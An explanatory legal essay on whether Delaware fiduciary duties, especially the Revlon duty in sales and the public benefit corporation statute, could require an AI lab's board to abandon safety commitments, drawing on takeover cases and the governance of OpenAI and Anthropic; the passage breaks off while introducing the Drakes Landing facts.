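# Can Fiduciary Duties in an Acquisition or Sale Override an AI Lab's Safety Commitments?

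## What do directors owe shareholders, and what legal force does a safety commitment have?

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. In certain sales of a company, those duties have meant getting the best price. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made safety commitments, which are promises to limit, test, delay or secure their systems. Keeping such a promise can reduce a developer's revenue, and a buyer might pay more for a company that was free to break it. Whether directors could then have a legal duty to abandon the promise depends first on what kind of company they run and what kind of document contains the promise, and then on takeover law.

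OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the developers with the most unusual arrangements. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, which announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its first public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI reportedly plans its own offering in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

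### Who decides, and under whose law

In the typical American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). The board hires and fires the executive officers, who run the company day to day. Shareholders vote on a few large steps, such as most mergers, and can elect different directors, but they cannot give the directors orders between elections. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, quoted an older ruling on this point in its 2013 *Trados* decision, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*: "Directors are not thermometers, existing to register the ever-changing sentiments of stockholders."

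In start-ups, however, venture capital firms usually want board seats in return for their money, and they take preferred shares, which often carry a veto over certain corporate actions, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Where those investors hold most of the votes, the board answers to them in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to avoid that kind of investor control.

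Delaware law governs disputes between directors and shareholders at OpenAI and Anthropic, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. OpenAI's nonprofit and its business are both Delaware corporations headquartered in California, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and so is Anthropic. California still regulates what they do in the state, including how a charity there looks after its assets.

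### What directors owe, and how closely a court looks

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, by reading the material information, questioning it, and taking advice where needed. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. *Trados*, a dispute over the sale of a start-up that left its common shareholders with nothing, gives a standard account of loyalty, under which directors should maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

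This still leaves an ordinary company room for safety. The court accepted that a company may give to charity or pay higher wages at the expense of current profit, because directors can justify the cost as good for later profit. A board could defend months of safety testing in the same way, by arguing that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. But it could not announce that shareholders will be permanently poorer and that the benefit to humanity makes up for their loss.

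The standard of conduct is what the law expects of directors, but a judge deciding a lawsuit applies a standard of review, which is how closely the court examines what they did. The *Trados* court wrote that the standard of review is more forgiving than the standard of conduct in every situation. Suppose a board holds back a profitable model for six months and a shareholder sues. If most of the directors had no personal stake, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that they acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The court would almost certainly uphold the delay, because it asks only whether the decision was rational unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption.

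Courts apply a stricter test, called enhanced scrutiny, when directors' own interests might subtly influence their decision. The directors must then prove that their motives were proper and their actions reasonable. Delaware's courts created this test for boards that fight off a hostile bid, since those directors may be protecting their own jobs, and later extended it to boards that sell the company. That extension produced the Revlon duty, which requires an ordinary company's directors to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders when they sell control. If a majority of the board has an actual conflict of interest, the court applies its strictest test, entire fairness, and the directors must prove both fair dealing and a fair price.

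Exculpation clauses make personal liability even rarer. Delaware lets a company put one in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to spare directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Even without the clause, a plaintiff would normally have to prove gross negligence, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, and it does not stop a court from blocking a deal. Directors are therefore unlikely to pay damages for keeping a safety commitment honestly but carelessly, though they might if they invoke safety to stay in office.

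### Three legal forms

The directors of an ordinary corporation owe shareholders a duty to pursue long-term value, and members of the public have no standing to sue them for neglecting other interests. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have this form. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year before it switched to the ordinary form in 2024, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how company law already governs AI. Safety commitments at these companies must make long-term business sense, but under the business judgment rule courts rarely test whether they do.

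A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders can collect dividends and sell their stock, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, states that benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, became a PBC in October 2025. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* says that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". The duty to balance lets directors put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but does not require them to.

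A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general usually enforces those duties. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. This form protects a mission well but makes it hard to raise capital, and in 2019 OpenAI added a profit-making arm. Today the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. But the two boards overlap heavily. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under this arrangement, reports that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the Group's board.

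### Where the promise sits

The weakest safety commitment is a published policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that from 2023 the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and described its new safety roadmap as a set of public goals, not hard commitments. It blamed the change on ambiguous tests of capability, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one developer to achieve alone. An executive added that unilateral promises made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead",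 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. None of these reasons was a duty to shareholders. Anthropic's own list shows three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

Safety policies have some legal weight. Investors can sue a company for misleading them about its safety practices. But such a claim concerns whether the company described its practices accurately, so the company can avoid one by openly promising less.

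A contract is stronger, because it gives another party a right to go to court. As part of OpenAI's restructuring, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation required the business, OpenAI Group, to sign a contract giving the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective approval right over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can even halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback.

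Still, a company can breach a contract and pay damages, unless a court orders it to perform, and the two sides can agree to change the terms. Here the other side is the Foundation, whose board is nearly identical to the company's. Fiduciary duty can also limit how much a contract protects. The *Trados* court explained that directors owe their loyalty to shareholders, not to people with contractual claims on the company. They should pursue shareholders' interests as far as they can while keeping the company's contractual promises, and use any discretion a contract leaves them for shareholders' benefit. In an ordinary company, then, a loosely worded safety contract would offer little protection. The public cannot judge how strict OpenAI's contract is because, as Not For Private Gain noted, the company had not disclosed as of September 2026 how it interprets "safety and security".

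A clause in the certificate of incorporation can change directors' duties, because Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. According to the memorandum, OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general had pressed for this priority, and Delaware News (2025) lists the primacy of the safety mission among her main concerns in reviewing the restructuring. A director who let the share price influence a decision about a dangerous model would breach OpenAI Group's certificate, whereas in a PBC without such a clause, stockholders' financial interests are one of three factors that directors are legally required to weigh. Removing such a clause normally takes a board resolution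 and a shareholder vote, so its survival depends on the people who hold those votes.

The remaining kind of commitment is statutory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. However, the developer chooses much of what goes into the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, provides for stopping further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI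 published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the California law. The penalty applies to this newer framework, not the older one, and by Not For Private Gain's reading the newer one does not provide for stopping development.

Delaware law does not let a board treat a $1 million penalty as a fee for breaking the law, even though the penalty is trivial beside a share offering worth about $93.5 billion. *The Delaware Way* explains that the duty of loyalty begins with keeping the company within its certificate, and that a director cannot cause a company to break the law to make a profit. Shareholders therefore cannot invoke fiduciary duty to demand that directors violate a safety statute or a safety clause in the certificate to get a better price. Directors may try to change those limits lawfully, by proposing an amendment or by rewriting a framework and giving notice. A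 published policy sets no such limit, so whether to keep it is an ordinary business decision.

### How a commitment can fall

If a shareholder sues and proves that the directors breached a duty, a court can block a deal that would have protected the lab's safety commitment, or strike down the board's defence against a buyer who would drop it. This is very unlikely outside a takeover fight or a sale of control, because the business judgment rule gives directors so much latitude.

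A board can far more easily choose to give the commitment up, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Directors may also make that choice because they misunderstand the law. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes up an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that public companies will shed their social commitments over time. They attribute this to fear of a less scrupulous bidder and to directors' mistaken belief that they have a fiduciary duty to maximise shareholder value. A board that held this belief would abandon a safety commitment even though the law left it free to keep it.

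New owners can also use their votes to end the commitment. Whoever acquires most of the votes in an ordinary company can elect new directors, who may then rewrite its policies, renegotiate its contracts and propose amendments to its certificate. This requires no breach of duty or court approval. Buying most of the ordinary shares would not be enough at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the OpenAI Foundation can choose most of OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose most of Anthropic's.

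## When must an ordinary company be sold to the highest bidder?

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can turn down a high offer, though a court will check their reasons. The duty to get the best price arises when they decide to sell control, and from then on they can consider almost nobody except the shareholders. A board therefore has much more freedom to protect a safety commitment by staying independent than by choosing a careful buyer. For public benefit corporations, the July 2026 *Drakes Landing* ruling replaced the aim of the best price with a balance of interests, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

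### Revlon and its noteholders

In June 1985 Ronald Perelman, the head of Pantry Pride, suggested buying the cosmetics maker Revlon for $40 to $50 a share. Revlon's chief executive dismissed the price as well below the company's value. Revlon also rebuffed Perelman's later approaches, perhaps partly because of the chief executive's "strong personal antipathy" to him, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). In August Revlon's bankers told the board that $45 a share was grossly inadequate. They thought Perelman could get $60 to $70 a share by buying the company with borrowed money and selling it in pieces.

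The board's first defence was a poison pill, a plan that makes a hostile purchase far more expensive by giving every shareholder except the bidder a valuable right once the bidder's stake passes a set level. At Revlon, once a bidder's stake passed 20%, the other shareholders could swap each share for a $65 note. The board's second defence was to buy back 10 million shares, paying mostly with another kind of note, a promise to repay the holder with interest by 1995. The terms of these notes limited Revlon's freedom to borrow more or sell assets, which made the notes safer and a takeover harder for Perelman.

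Perelman kept bidding and reached $53 on 1 October. Two days later the board agreed to sell to Forstmann Little, an investment firm, for $56 in cash, and to waive the protective terms of the notes. The notes fell from about 100 to 87.50, and their holders threatened to sue. Pantry Pride then bid $56.25. Forstmann answered with $57.25 and a promise to restore the notes to their full value. In return, Revlon had to stop dealing with other buyers and set aside a $25 million cancellation fee. If a rival acquired 40% of the shares, Forstmann could also buy two Revlon divisions for $525 million, at least $100 million less than the bankers thought they were worth. The directors accepted unanimously, citing the higher price, the protection of the noteholders and Forstmann's firm financing. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $58 and asked the courts to block Forstmann's terms.

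The Delaware Supreme Court approved of the early defences because the board had been resisting a low bid, and the pill had helped push Pantry Pride's offers from $42 to $58. But when the board authorised talks with other buyers, it accepted that Revlon was for sale, and the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". A board may normally consider other groups if shareholders also get some related benefit, but the court held that concern for anyone other than shareholders is inappropriate during an auction. The directors had breached their duty of loyalty by ending the bidding to help the noteholders.

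The board's other two reasons did not justify its decision either. Forstmann's extra dollar was worth less than it looked because shareholders would have waited longer for the money, and the court thought the differences in financing were "nominal at best".

### Are members of the public like noteholders?

The noteholders' position differs from the public's. Their contract expressly allowed the waiver that hurt them, and the court reasoned that they had accepted that risk when they took the notes. Most people whom an AI system might harm have accepted no such risk and have no way to bargain with its developer. Revlon's directors also had a selfish motive, since the noteholders were threatening to sue. The court found that the main benefit of the Forstmann deal went to the directors, who escaped personal liability. A board that took a lower price to keep a dangerous model off the market would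 get no such personal benefit.

These differences might make a judge more sympathetic, but they probably would not change the result, because the court stated its rule for "non-stockholder interests" in general. The noteholders also had a better legal claim than the public would have, since they had enforceable rights against Revlon and had exchanged Revlon shares for the notes only weeks earlier. If Revlon's directors could not favour them beyond the terms of their contract, it is hard to see how a lab's directors could rely on a policy the lab can rewrite at any time to favour members of the public, who have no contract.

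Directors of an independent lab can argue that safety protects shareholders from lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, but a cash sale removes that argument. The former shareholders own none of the company after the sale, so they lose nothing as investors if the new owner causes a disaster a year later. The directors therefore cannot justify a lower price by the losses that caution would prevent, because preventing those losses would not give the former shareholders the "rationally related benefit" that the court required.

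Safety commitments in statutes and binding contracts are more durable, because the company still has those obligations after its shares are sold. But they apply whether the buyer is careful or careless, so they give the board little reason to prefer one over the other.

### What puts a company up for sale

Much of the litigation since 1986 has been about which deals bring in the Revlon duty. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1989) is the most useful case for a board with a mission. Time, the magazine publisher, agreed in March 1989 to merge with the film and music company Warner, paying in its own shares. Several outside directors feared that an entertainment business would damage what they called the "Time Culture", meaning the company's reputation for journalistic integrity. They insisted on terms that would keep Time's people in charge of the merged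 company. They also paid for this. Market prices implied that each Warner share was worth 0.38 of a Time share, but Time agreed to give 0.465, about 22% more, and two directors argued for a premium specifically to protect the culture. (Time's banker had another reason, Warner's rapid growth.)

Then on 7 June Paramount, a rival entertainment company, offered $175 in cash for each Time share, which had been trading at $126. Time's directors feared that shareholders would take the cash and vote against the merger with Warner, so they restructured it as a purchase of Warner. The purchase would use mostly borrowed money and need no vote by Time's shareholders. Paramount raised its offer to $200. The board refused again, and Paramount and a group of shareholders sued.

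The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a board has no automatic duty to maximise shareholder value in the short term, "even in the context of a takeover". It described two situations that trigger the Revlon duty, without ruling out others. In the first, a company starts an active bidding process to sell itself or to carry out a reorganisation that clearly breaks it up. In the second, it responds to a bid by abandoning its long-term strategy and seeking a different deal that involves a break-up. Time had done neither, so the business judgment rule protected the original merger, including its premium. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Time's shares closed at $137.50 on the day of the ruling, which was $62.50 less than Paramount had offered.

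The trial judge had reached the same result for a different reason, which later became the more important one. Warner's shareholders would have owned about 62% of the merged company, but no single holder would have controlled it. Control would have stayed with a large, changing group of unconnected investors, as before the merger, and a future buyer could still have paid them a premium for it.

Four years later Paramount was the target. Its board had agreed to combine with Viacom, a media company controlled by its chairman, Sumner Redstone, and the agreement included terms designed to keep other bidders out. By the time *QVC Network, Inc. v. Paramount Communications Inc.* went to trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, Viacom was offering $85 in cash for 51% of Paramount's shares, with securities for the rest. QVC, a television shopping company, was offering $90 for the same percentage.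 Paramount's directors refused to negotiate with QVC, saying their contract with Viacom prevented it.

In *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking Paramount's defences against QVC's bid. Paramount's planned merger with Viacom would have made its public shareholders a minority in a company that one man controlled. Those shareholders could sell control only once, so the directors had to get the best value for it, even though Paramount was not being broken up. The contract with Viacom did not excuse the directors, because they cannot sign away their fiduciary duties.

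How a buyer pays, and who controls the buyer, can therefore matter more than what it plans to do with the lab. Suppose an ordinary lab with dispersed shareholders merged with Microsoft for Microsoft shares. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the Revlon duty would normally not apply, and the lab's directors could accept a somewhat lower price from a partner whose safety practices they trusted. They would still need a business reason and, usually, shareholder approval. If the same lab merged with Meta for shares, the duty would apply under *QVC*, because the lab's investors would join a company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. An all-cash sale to either company would also trigger the duty. Deals paid partly in cash are harder to classify. The Court of Chancery thought in its 2011 *Smurfit-Stone* ruling that a price of half cash and half shares probably triggered the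 duty.

### Refusing to sell at all

A board that rejects a bid must still justify its defences under the test from the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 *Unocal* decision. In that case, the bidder had made a two-stage offer, and shareholders who held out in the first stage risked worse treatment in the second. Before the business judgment rule protects a defence, the directors must prove that they had reasonable grounds to believe there was a danger to the company's policy and effectiveness. They do this by showing good faith and a reasonable investigation. They must also prove that the defence was reasonable in relation to that danger.

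Directors may consider a fairly broad list of dangers. The Delaware Supreme Court repeated in *Time* that they may consider an offer's price, timing and legality, the risk that it will never close, the quality of any securities offered, and the effect on groups other than shareholders. A lab's board could count the public among those groups, but under *Revlon* it would have to connect the public's interest to some benefit for shareholders.

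*Time* suggests how to make that connection. Time's directors, twelve of whom were outsiders on a board of sixteen, had been planning the move into entertainment since 1983, years before Paramount's bid. The court said that directors need not abandon "a deliberately conceived corporate plan" for a quick profit unless there was clearly no basis to sustain it. A lab whose board had long argued that careful development wins business customers and avoids ruinous liability could defend that plan against a bidder who would scrap it. If the board adopted this strategy only after the bid arrived, a judge would have good reason to be suspicious.

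*Air Products v. Airgas* shows that a board can use a poison pill to block an offer for more than a year. Air Products offered $70 a share in cash for its rival Airgas, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Airgas Poison Pill* (2011). The offer was fully financed and covered every share, so it did not pressure shareholders the way the offer in *Unocal* did. Airgas also had a staggered board, so shareholders could replace only some of its directors at each annual election. Air Products won a third of the seats, but its nominees eventually agreed with the existing directors, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011).

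The Delaware Court of Chancery let the pill stand and concluded that the power to defeat an inadequate hostile offer "ultimately lies with the board of directors". Air Products withdrew its $5.9 billion bid shortly afterwards, as Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill* reports. Still, the court denied that a board can "just say never". The directors won on financial grounds, by persuading the judge that they honestly believed, on good evidence, that the company was worth more than $70 a share.

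Five months earlier the same judge, William Chandler, had struck down a poison pill that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, defended as a way to protect its public-service mission. The online auction company eBay owned 28.4% of Craigslist, and two men, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, held the rest and dominated the board, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist charged for very little. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a pill that kept eBay from buying more shares and made its stake hard to sell in one piece. They argued that after their deaths eBay could buy their shares from their heirs and turn Craigslist away from that mission to make more money, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

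Chandler applied the *Unocal* test and cancelled the pill. He found that a possible change in corporate culture was not a sufficient threat by itself, because a culture defended this way must "lead at some point to value for stockholders". Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to prove that theirs did, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The law firm Morris James concluded in *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) that people who want to run a company as a hobby should be careful whose money they take.

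The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Chandler did not order Craigslist to raise its prices, and he let Newmark and Buckmaster keep a staggered board. They also kept their majority, which they had no duty to sell. They lost the pill because directors hold it for the benefit of all shareholders, and they had used it for a purpose that some shareholders did not share. The case also does not rule out a defence based on safety. Newmark and Buckmaster failed because they lacked evidence that their culture was profitable. An AI lab could have considerable evidence that its caution is, such as contracts with customers who chose it for that reason, or an insurer's terms. But a board that told the court it was protecting humanity whatever the cost to shareholders would be making the argument that failed for Craigslist, though with higher stakes.

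### Did Twitter's board have to accept Musk's offer?

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share in cash for Twitter, an ordinary Delaware company. He polled his followers online, and 83.5% said that shareholders rather than the board should decide (Fortune, 2022). The board then adopted a poison pill, but within two weeks of the offer it agreed to sell at that price, about $44 billion in total. When Musk tried to back out in the summer, Twitter sued to hold him to the deal, and he completed it in October.

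Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has argued that the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties. This is too strong as a general rule. Airgas's directors refused a fully financed cash offer for over a year, and Time's directors turned down a bid almost 60% above the earlier market price. In each case, the court asked whether the directors had an honest and informed reason to think their own plan was better for the company, not whether the offer was high.

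Gadinis's claim is more convincing if it is about Twitter's particular facts. Twitter's bankers advised that $54.20 was fair, and technology shares were falling. If the directors privately believed that they could never get the shares to $54.20 on their own, and refused only because they distrusted Musk's plans for the site, they could not have used the Airgas defence, since they would not have thought the price inadequate. They would have had to defend Twitter's culture without evidence that it was worth anything to shareholders, and Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they lacked such evidence. So the duty to accept, if there was one, depended on what the directors themselves believed about Twitter's value. A board with a credible plan worth $60 a share could have refused the same offer.

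Once Twitter's board decided to sell for cash, the Revlon duty applied, and the directors could not have accepted a lower price to protect staff or the site's stated values. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) see more than legal compulsion at work. They write that Twitter's leaders "chose to disregard" those interests, and they argue that corporate leaders in general have little incentive to serve anyone else beyond what helps shareholders. Directors of an AI lab who stand to gain from a sale may therefore cite fiduciary duty for a decision they wanted to make anyway. Twitter had no explicit protections for other interests built into its structure, but Board Agenda's *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale overstated* (2023) mentioned the clothing company Patagonia and OpenAI as businesses that did.

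### Two bids for one lab

Imagine an ordinary AI lab with 100 million shares, dispersed owners and a published safety policy. Its board has decided to sell. The first buyer offers $100 a share in cash and will keep the policy. The second offers $110 a share in cash and will drop it. The second offer is worth $1 billion more in total, but the directors would much rather sell to the first buyer.

The directors may compare what the bids are worth after accounting for whether and when the money will arrive. Suppose the shares would be worth $70 if a deal collapsed, and the board thinks the first buyer's $100 bid has a 95% chance of closing. The expected value of that bid is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $70, or $98.50. If the second buyer's $110 bid has a chance *p* of closing, its expected value is $110*p* + $70(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is about 71%. A board that reasonably believed competition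 regulators were more than 71% likely to approve the second deal should prefer it. If the board reasonably put the chance at 60%, the lower bid would be better for shareholders, and the directors could take it.

Delay matters in the same way. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $110 paid after eighteen months is worth about $98 today, roughly the same as $100 paid after three months. The court made this kind of adjustment to Forstmann's bid in *Revlon*. Financing also matters if one buyer has the cash and the other has only a banker who is confident of raising it, but the *Revlon* court warned against giving small differences much weight. Boards do choose lower bids on such grounds. Vanderbilt Law School's *Selling the Studio* discusses the Warner Bros. Discovery board's decision to accept a lower-priced deal with Netflix over a higher all-cash bid from Paramount, and expects any lawsuit to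 raise the question of whether the board wrongly favoured certainty over price.

Safety can enter this calculation indirectly. The second buyer's plan to drop the policy might lead a regulator to hold up the deal, or cause so many researchers to resign that the buyer could walk away under the terms of its offer. The directors may weigh those risks because they threaten the $110. They may also weigh the lab's legal exposure before closing, and they must refuse any term that would have the lab break a safety statute. If the second buyer paid partly in its own shares, the directors could consider how an AI disaster would affect the value of those shares. In an all-cash deal, they may not deduct anything for harm that the public might suffer after closing.

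The second buyer can answer most of the permitted objections. Suppose it promises to pay the lab $1 billion if regulators block the deal. That adds $10 a share to what shareholders would have if the deal failed, so the two bids are now equal if the second buyer's deal has a 62% chance of closing, instead of 71%. The buyer could also line up firmer financing or agree to sell a business that worries the regulators. A board that raised a new doubt each time the buyer improved its terms would look as if it was favouring the other bidder, which is what the court condemned at Revlon.

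The directors may ask the second buyer to keep the safety policy. If it agreed and still paid $110, the directors could get the higher price and keep the policy. If it agreed but cut its price to $105, they would have to prefer its $110 offer without the policy, assuming both offers were equally certain. They could also press the first buyer to raise its bid. If both buyers ended at the same price on equally reliable terms, the board could probably choose the one that would keep the policy, since shareholders would lose nothing.

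Before they decided to sell, the directors could have refused both bids and kept the safety policy if they honestly believed, after proper inquiry, that the lab's own plan was worth more than $110 a share. Once they had decided to sell, they could not lawfully accept the $100 bid over the $110 bid to keep the policy.

### If the board takes the lower bid anyway

Suppose the directors sign with the first buyer at $100 and say openly that they did it for safety. The second buyer would probably sue, as Pantry Pride did, and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the deal. Delaware's courts can decide these cases within weeks. Pantry Pride challenged the Forstmann terms on 14 October 1985, the trial court had blocked them by 23 October, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 1 November.

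Shareholders who want to stop a merger need to sue before it closes, because courts almost never undo a completed one (*Brief Introduction to Fiduciary Duties of Directors under Delaware Law*, 2023). Those who sue later can usually ask only for money, and they rarely get it from directors. Exculpation clauses protect directors from damages for carelessness, so shareholders must prove disloyalty or bad faith.

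The Delaware Supreme Court's 2009 *Lyondell* decision made it very hard for shareholders to prove that directors sold a company in bad faith. The directors of Lyondell, a chemical company, had agreed to sell it for $48 a share after less than a week of negotiation, without looking for other buyers. The court dismissed the claim for damages. It held that directors who try imperfectly to get the best price have not acted in bad faith, and that the shareholders needed to show that the board knowingly and completely failed to do its job. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Claim Seeking Damages* describes another sale case, which failed because nothing in it was "essentially inexplicable on any ground other than bad faith".

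*Lyondell* protects boards that were hasty or clumsy in pursuing the best price, so it may be of limited help to the lab's directors. If they know that the Revlon duty applies and deliberately accept $1 billion less to protect the public, they have chosen not to pursue the best price. A court could call that a conscious disregard of duty, which an exculpation clause does not cover, even if the motive is admirable. A board that quietly overestimated the regulatory risk of the $110 bid would face much less risk of personal liability than one that stated its real reason.

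The shareholders could remove most of that danger by approving the deal. In *Corwin* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when a majority of disinterested shareholders approve a deal in a fully informed and uncoerced vote, the business judgment rule protects it from a later claim for damages. The court explained that the *Unocal* and *Revlon* tests are mainly meant to help judges stop a bad deal before it closes. To rely on *Corwin*, the lab's board would have to tell shareholders about the $110 bid and explain why it preferred $100. If most disinterested shareholders still voted for the lower price, the directors would face little risk of having to pay damages. But investors who care mainly about money would vote no, and could then sell to the second buyer.

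## Does the duty to get the best price bind a public benefit corporation?

The only court to rule on the question, the Delaware Court of Chancery, held in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (29 July 2026) that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) who sell control need not seek the highest price. Directors of a PBC lab can therefore choose a careful buyer over a higher bidder with much less legal risk than directors of an ordinary lab. They can also choose the higher bidder, because the law protects nearly any balance that informed directors strike if they have no personal stake in the deal.

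### What the statute requires

Delaware authorised the PBC in 2013, and the rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be almost any positive effect on people or communities other than the company's shareholders. Reducing a harm counts, so preventing AI accidents would qualify.

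Section 365(a) requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. This balancing requirement is mandatory, but the section does not specify how much weight each interest gets or which takes priority. A board that nearly always favoured shareholders and one that nearly always favoured the public could both claim to have struck a balance.

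The safe harbour in section 365(b) makes that claim hard to challenge. Directors meet their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is a very low bar, since a decision meets it if any sensible person could have approved it. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call the provision in effect a business judgment rule written into statute. At an ordinary company, that rule normally gives way to enhanced scrutiny when the board sells control, but the text of section 365(b) makes no exception for a sale.

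Under Section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to meet the balancing requirement does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether an exculpation clause spares the director from damages, or whether the company may cover the director's legal costs. A company can reverse this rule in its certificate. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict, unless it would do so at an ordinary company. In a sale, a director with a million shares would personally gain $10 million from a bid that was $10 a share higher, and could still count as disinterested when weighing that bid against the public's safety.

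Until 2020, a PBC needed a supermajority shareholder vote to become an ordinary company, and an ordinary company needed one to become a PBC. Delaware then dropped both requirements, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) recounts. This made the form easier to adopt and to abandon. Unless the certificate requires more, a board can now propose a conversion and a simple majority of the votes can approve it. So a buyer with 51% of the votes in a PBC without special voting arrangements can elect a willing board and then vote to remove the public benefit from the certificate. Before 2020, the holders of the other 49% could have blocked the removal.

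### Who can sue a PBC's board

Section 365(b) also rules out lawsuits by the people whom the form is supposed to help. Directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Someone whom an AI system injured might sue the company over the injury under other laws, but could not sue its directors for neglecting the balance. Nor does the subchapter give a state attorney general or a regulator the power to enforce it. (OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is a separate source of obligations.)

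Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 excludes most of them. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, which would be a $10 billion stake in a private PBC worth $500 billion. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

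A public listing therefore makes it far easier to sue. A thousand people who each owned $2,000 of Anthropic's stock could bring a case together if they thought the board was neglecting safety. But they would be suing as shareholders and would have to overcome the safe harbour. If they sued on the company's behalf, they would normally also need to have owned shares when the board made its decision.

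The company must also give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and it does not have to publish the statement unless the certificate or bylaws require it.

### The rescue of MPower

MPower Financing, the PBC in *Drakes Landing*, lends international students money to attend American universities. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), it seemed to be heading towards profit in late 2024 but was running short of cash. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million on 31 January 2025, and an attempt to sell new shares had failed.

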